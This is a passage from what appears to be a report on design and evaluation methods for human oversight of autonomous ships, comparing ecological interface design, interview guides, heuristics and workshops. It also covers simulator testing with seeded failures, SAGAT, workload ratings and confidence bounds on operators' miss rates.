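SHERPA starts from the tasks a designer expects people to do, whereas cognitive work analysis starts from the limits within which they have to work, whatever they decide to do. For example, a boat needs enough water under it during a survey, a rescue or an engine fire. Analysing such limits can therefore help in situations for which nobody has written a procedure.

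The full method has five stages, and its best-known product is the abstraction hierarchy from the first stage. For an uncrewed survey boat, part of it might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | Map the seabed without harming anyone |
| Measures of success | Area covered; distance from hazards |
| General functions | Follow survey lines; keep clear of shallow water |
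| What the equipment does | The depth sounder measures depth; the rudder turns the boat |
| Physical objects | Depth sounder, rudder, motor, battery |

For any entry in the table, the entries above it show why it is there, and those below show how the boat achieves it. If the depth sounder fails, an operator can see that keeping clear of shallow water is at risk and look for another way to do it, such as using a chart.

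A later stage examines the mental processes operators use to do the work. They may respond almost automatically to what they see, follow a familiar rule, or reason from their knowledge of the system. Reasoning takes the most effort, but operators need it when a problem is new. Ecological interface design uses both analyses to create a display that lets operators see the limits directly instead of calculating them.

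Suppose the survey boat is travelling at 4 metres a second towards shallow water. The operator's reaction time and the radio link delay add up to 20 seconds, during which the boat covers 80 metres, and it needs another 60 metres to stop. An ordinary display would show the speed, depth and link delay as three numbers. An ecological display could shade the 140 metres ahead of the boat, and the operator would have to act before the shading touched the shallows. If the link delay grew by five seconds, the shaded area would grow by 20 metres, and the operator would see that they had to act sooner.

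#### The submarine display study

Another Southampton project built and tested an ecological display. In *Human-Machine Interfaces for Future Submarine Control Rooms*, Fay (2023) studied how crews work out where other vessels are from the sounds they make. A sonar operator detects a vessel and its direction. Another operator then estimates its position, course and speed from how the direction changes over time, which is called target motion analysis. The two roles have separate displays, and Fay designed a single display that shows the information from both on a map.

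The design process added a step for uncertainty, in which the designer has to consider how the display will show the reliability of each value that might be wrong and how the operator can verify that value. The early design followed a careful analysis of the work but left out the "waterfall", a scrolling record of sound by direction and time. Fay put it back after experts who do the job reviewed the design and said it was vital.

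Each participant in the experiment used several displays, so that Fay could compare the same person's results on each. The comparisons included existing sonar and target motion displays, and a display from a user-centred design process.

| Measure | Ecological or existing? | Ecological or user-centred? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating other vessels' positions | Ecological better on objective performance overall | Ecological better |
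| Assigning trackers to sounds | Ecological better on objective performance overall | User-centred better |
| Usability ratings | Ecological better | User-centred better |
| Workload ratings | Ecological better | User-centred better |

The improvements over the existing displays were statistically significant, but the new display also merged two roles that the existing ones kept apart, so the improvements may not be due to ecological design. The comparison with the user-centred display is more informative. If people preferred that display to the ecological one, and the ecological one to the existing displays, then almost any careful redesign might have improved the ratings. Ecological design's particular advantage was in locating other vessels, the task most closely tied to the submarine's surroundings. Fay suggests combining ecological and user-centred design.

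The study is relevant to autonomous ships because a shore operator also has to build a picture of distant vessels from sensor data. It is much weaker evidence about supervising automation, because the participants were actively analysing the data rather than waiting for a rare failure or deciding whether to overrule a machine. A display that helps a busy analyst find a vessel may do little for someone who has watched an uneventful screen for three hours. Fay also notes that designers rarely use cognitive work analysis for the first system of its kind, and many autonomous systems are the first of their kind.

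### What other methods catch and cost

Smaller teams may not have time for a full analysis of this kind. One alternative is an interview guide from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) turns published research into general requirements under ten themes, including observability, predictability and directability, which also feature in interdependence analysis. A team interviews experts for about 90 minutes each, sorts their answers by theme, and rewrites the general requirements to suit its own system.

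McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five experts for every role. For a drone with a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager, that means at least nine interviews, or 13.5 hours before any analysis. The interviews are worth the time because designers can learn from them, for example, that pilots expect a warning when the weather makes a plan impossible. Designers are less likely to learn about habits that the experts don't notice in themselves.

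Reviewing a design against a checklist is cheaper still. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, condensed 120 articles into 14 rules of thumb. A reviewer tries out the system and scores it from 1 to 5 on each rule. One rule says that displays should put current data in context. For example, a hospital alarm may keep sounding for a marathon runner because their resting heart rate is normally very low. If the display also showed the patient's normal rate, staff could see that the alarm limit is wrong for them. A drone's engine temperature could need similar context. Reviewers can find that a display lacks a trend line, but they can't tell whether a tired operator would look at one.

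Some problems begin with the machine's output, and a team can look for these before it has a display to review. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, draw the human's and the machine's decisions as two loops and mark every point where information passes between them. At each point, the analyst asks how the output could fail, for instance by being inaccurate or by changing a great deal after a small change in the input. The analyst also considers whether people might use the output in ways the designer did not intend, and then traces the consequences.

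In one invented example, an AI system recommends a landing order for aircraft. If the recommendation keeps changing, a controller may start to ignore it, or may accept it without understanding it. Making the software more stable might solve this, but a review of the screen alone could easily miss that solution. The method needs no participants, but it depends heavily on the analyst's imagination.

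Tedium is harder to predict from a diagram. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which people first did an oversight job and then designed an interface for it. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for two exam exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective.

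The participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI system reached its marks, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other people doing the same job. A shore operator whose routine work is mostly checking could well want similar things, although marking exams is very different from supervising a ship. Each workshop took only two sessions of two hours, so a company could try this with its own operators.

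*The machine as a partner* describes how designers used PRODEC, a more ambitious method, to develop virtual assistants for fighter pilots. They start with scenarios of how the work should go, then look for unplanned tasks as people do the work in a simulation. For example, a pilot might start double-checking one of the assistant's suggestions before each attack. The designers can then change the assistant, the pilot's training or both. PRODEC can reveal how the job changes, but it requires a working simulation and repeated access to pilots.

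| Method | Main cost | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | Detailed task analysis | Comparisons of predicted and actual errors |
| Ecological interface design | Long analysis and new software | Controlled experiments with users |
| MITRE guide | At least three interviews per role | Requirements drawn from published research |
| Joint activity heuristics | A few hours per reviewer | Feedback from 21 practitioners |
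| Early interaction analysis | Analysts' time | An invented example |
| Co-design workshops | Four hours per group | Four workshops on exam marking |
| PRODEC | A simulator and expert users | Industrial case studies |

Ecological interface design has the best evidence of better outcomes, since experiments have compared people's performance with and without it. Fay also cites earlier work in which such displays helped people detect and diagnose faults. The evidence for SHERPA shows that analysts can predict errors people later make, but not that the remedies work. The evidence for the other methods consists of case studies, examples or practitioners' opinions. *The machine as a partner* calls its own study "essentially methodological" and describes PRODEC as a work in progress.

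The cheap methods are still worth using even though the evidence is weak. A checklist review that finds one misleading label has probably justified its cost. But a company should not present a completed checklist or a set of interviews as proof that its operators can catch failures.

### Asking people about a job that does not exist

Any method that relies on users faces the objection that people can't describe a job that nobody has done yet. Ship's officers may ask for a copy of the bridge because it is familiar, or fail to mention something they have never had to ask for, such as the vibration of the engine.

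Lynch faced this problem even with some real operators to interview. One had 50,000 hours, but the other six had between 180 and 600 each. They could still describe what they had lost in moving ashore, including the sound and motion of the vessel. Lynch also cites another team that designed a ship control centre after talking to air traffic controllers and operators of autonomous buses. These people already supervise vehicles from a distance, so they can describe some of the difficulties from experience.

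Testing a prototype works better because people no longer have to imagine the job. The exam markers tried checking everything and found it was hopeless, and the submarine experts noticed that the waterfall display was missing when they saw the design. Neither discovery required a finished product. Even with just a paper screen and a colleague playing the part of the software, designers can find out that an operator doesn't know which ship has sent a request for help.

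Simulation adds time pressure, other tasks and unexpected events. It can show things that interviews can't, such as whether an officer notices a frozen depth reading. But the simulated vessel behaves as its designers think it will, so the simulation can contain their mistakes about how the real one fails. Participants' skills from their present jobs can also hide design problems. A deck officer with 20 years at sea may cope with a poor design that later operators who have never worked on a bridge could not manage. Teams should therefore test some people with no seagoing experience if the company may eventually hire them.

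### Testing operators in a simulator

A useful test has to include failures. When testing the survey boat, for example, the team could freeze the depth reading at 8 metres while the boat moves into shallower water. The chart shows the danger, but no alarm sounds. The team records when the operator first looks at the chart, when they realise the reading is wrong, and whether they stop the boat in time. The team should also vary the failure, since an operator who catches a frozen reading may miss one that drifts slowly.

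Counting how many operators succeed does not explain why the others failed. They may not have seen the chart, or may have seen it and trusted the sensor. One way to find out is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. The team freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions whose answers it can check. For the survey boat, these might be:

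- How deep is the water on the chart? (perception)
- Is the depth sensor working properly? (comprehension)
- When will the boat reach water that is too shallow? (projection)

Someone who answers only the first question correctly has seen the information but not understood it, so making the number larger would not help.

Asking about the depth sensor during a SAGAT freeze makes operators think about it. Teams can hide the important questions among others, or save them for the last freeze. SAGAT also tests memory, and an operator may not remember a depth but know exactly where to find it, which could be enough in practice. Freezing is impossible on a real voyage, so the results come only from simulation.

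Designers usually measure workload by asking operators about it. With the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration after a task. The ratings are quick to collect and easy to compare between designs. Fay used them in the submarine study.

A single workload rating can hide a short crisis. If an operator's workload is 20 out of 100 for 55 minutes and 90 for the next five, the average for the hour is only 26. Low ratings can also mislead, because an operator who has stopped checking the machine may report a low workload. Teams should therefore collect separate ratings for quiet and busy periods, and compare them with how many failures each operator caught.

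For a system that gives advice, the team should record how often operators accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice, as in the best transparency experiments. Collecting enough of the system's mistakes is difficult. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, an operator has to make about 6,000 decisions to see 60 wrong recommendations. The team can make errors more common in the test, but then operators have more reason to be suspicious than they would at work.

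### How many failures are enough?

Suppose operators catch all 60 of the failures that a team has seeded. It would be wrong to conclude that they never miss one. If the true miss rate is *p* and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in 60 is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

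The team can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate under these test conditions is below about 5%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of failures, which here gives exactly 5%. Stronger claims need much larger tests:

| Seeded failures | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If six operators face ten failures each, the 60 results are not independent, because someone who never looks at the chart may miss all ten. Suppose one operator in ten has this habit and misses every failure, while the rest catch them all. The true miss rate is then 10%, but a group of six has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of including nobody with the habit and so getting a perfect score. With 60 different operators and one failure each, the chance of a perfect score is about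 0.2%.

Testing 60 operators in two-hour sessions takes 120 hours of simulator time, and there may not be 60 people in the world qualified to operate a new kind of vessel. A company that can test only 20 people should report the 14% bound. It should not test each person on three failures and treat the results as 60 independent trials.

### Why expected failures make a design look better

Even a large test can overstate how well operators will oversee a system if participants expect a failure. Someone testing an autonomous ship in a laboratory will reasonably suspect that something is about to go wrong, and after the first failure they will be almost certain that another is coming. They will check the chart more often and keep their hands near the controls, which few operators would do after months of uneventful work.

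The effect could be large. In the image search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate was more than four times as high when targets were rare. If the same ratio applied to failures of an autonomous ship, a miss rate of 5% in a test with failures every few minutes would correspond to about 21% in service. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio, but a good score in such a test can be a poor guide to performance in service.

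The first failure each participant encounters is therefore the most valuable. A team can place it late in a long, otherwise routine session, and describe the session truthfully but broadly as a study of how people work with the display. Participants should agree beforehand that the team will withhold some details, and hear the full explanation afterwards. Later failures in the same session still help the team find which parts of a display cause trouble, but the team should report them separately and exclude them from the miss rate.

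A two-hour simulator session can't reproduce months of growing trust or fading skill. To measure those, a company would have to bring working operators back at intervals and compare their first responses in each session with those from earlier sessions. The designers also should not choose all the failures themselves, because they will tend to pick ones they have already prepared for. An experienced mariner from outside the team might suggest a case they missed, such as an encounter with a canoe.
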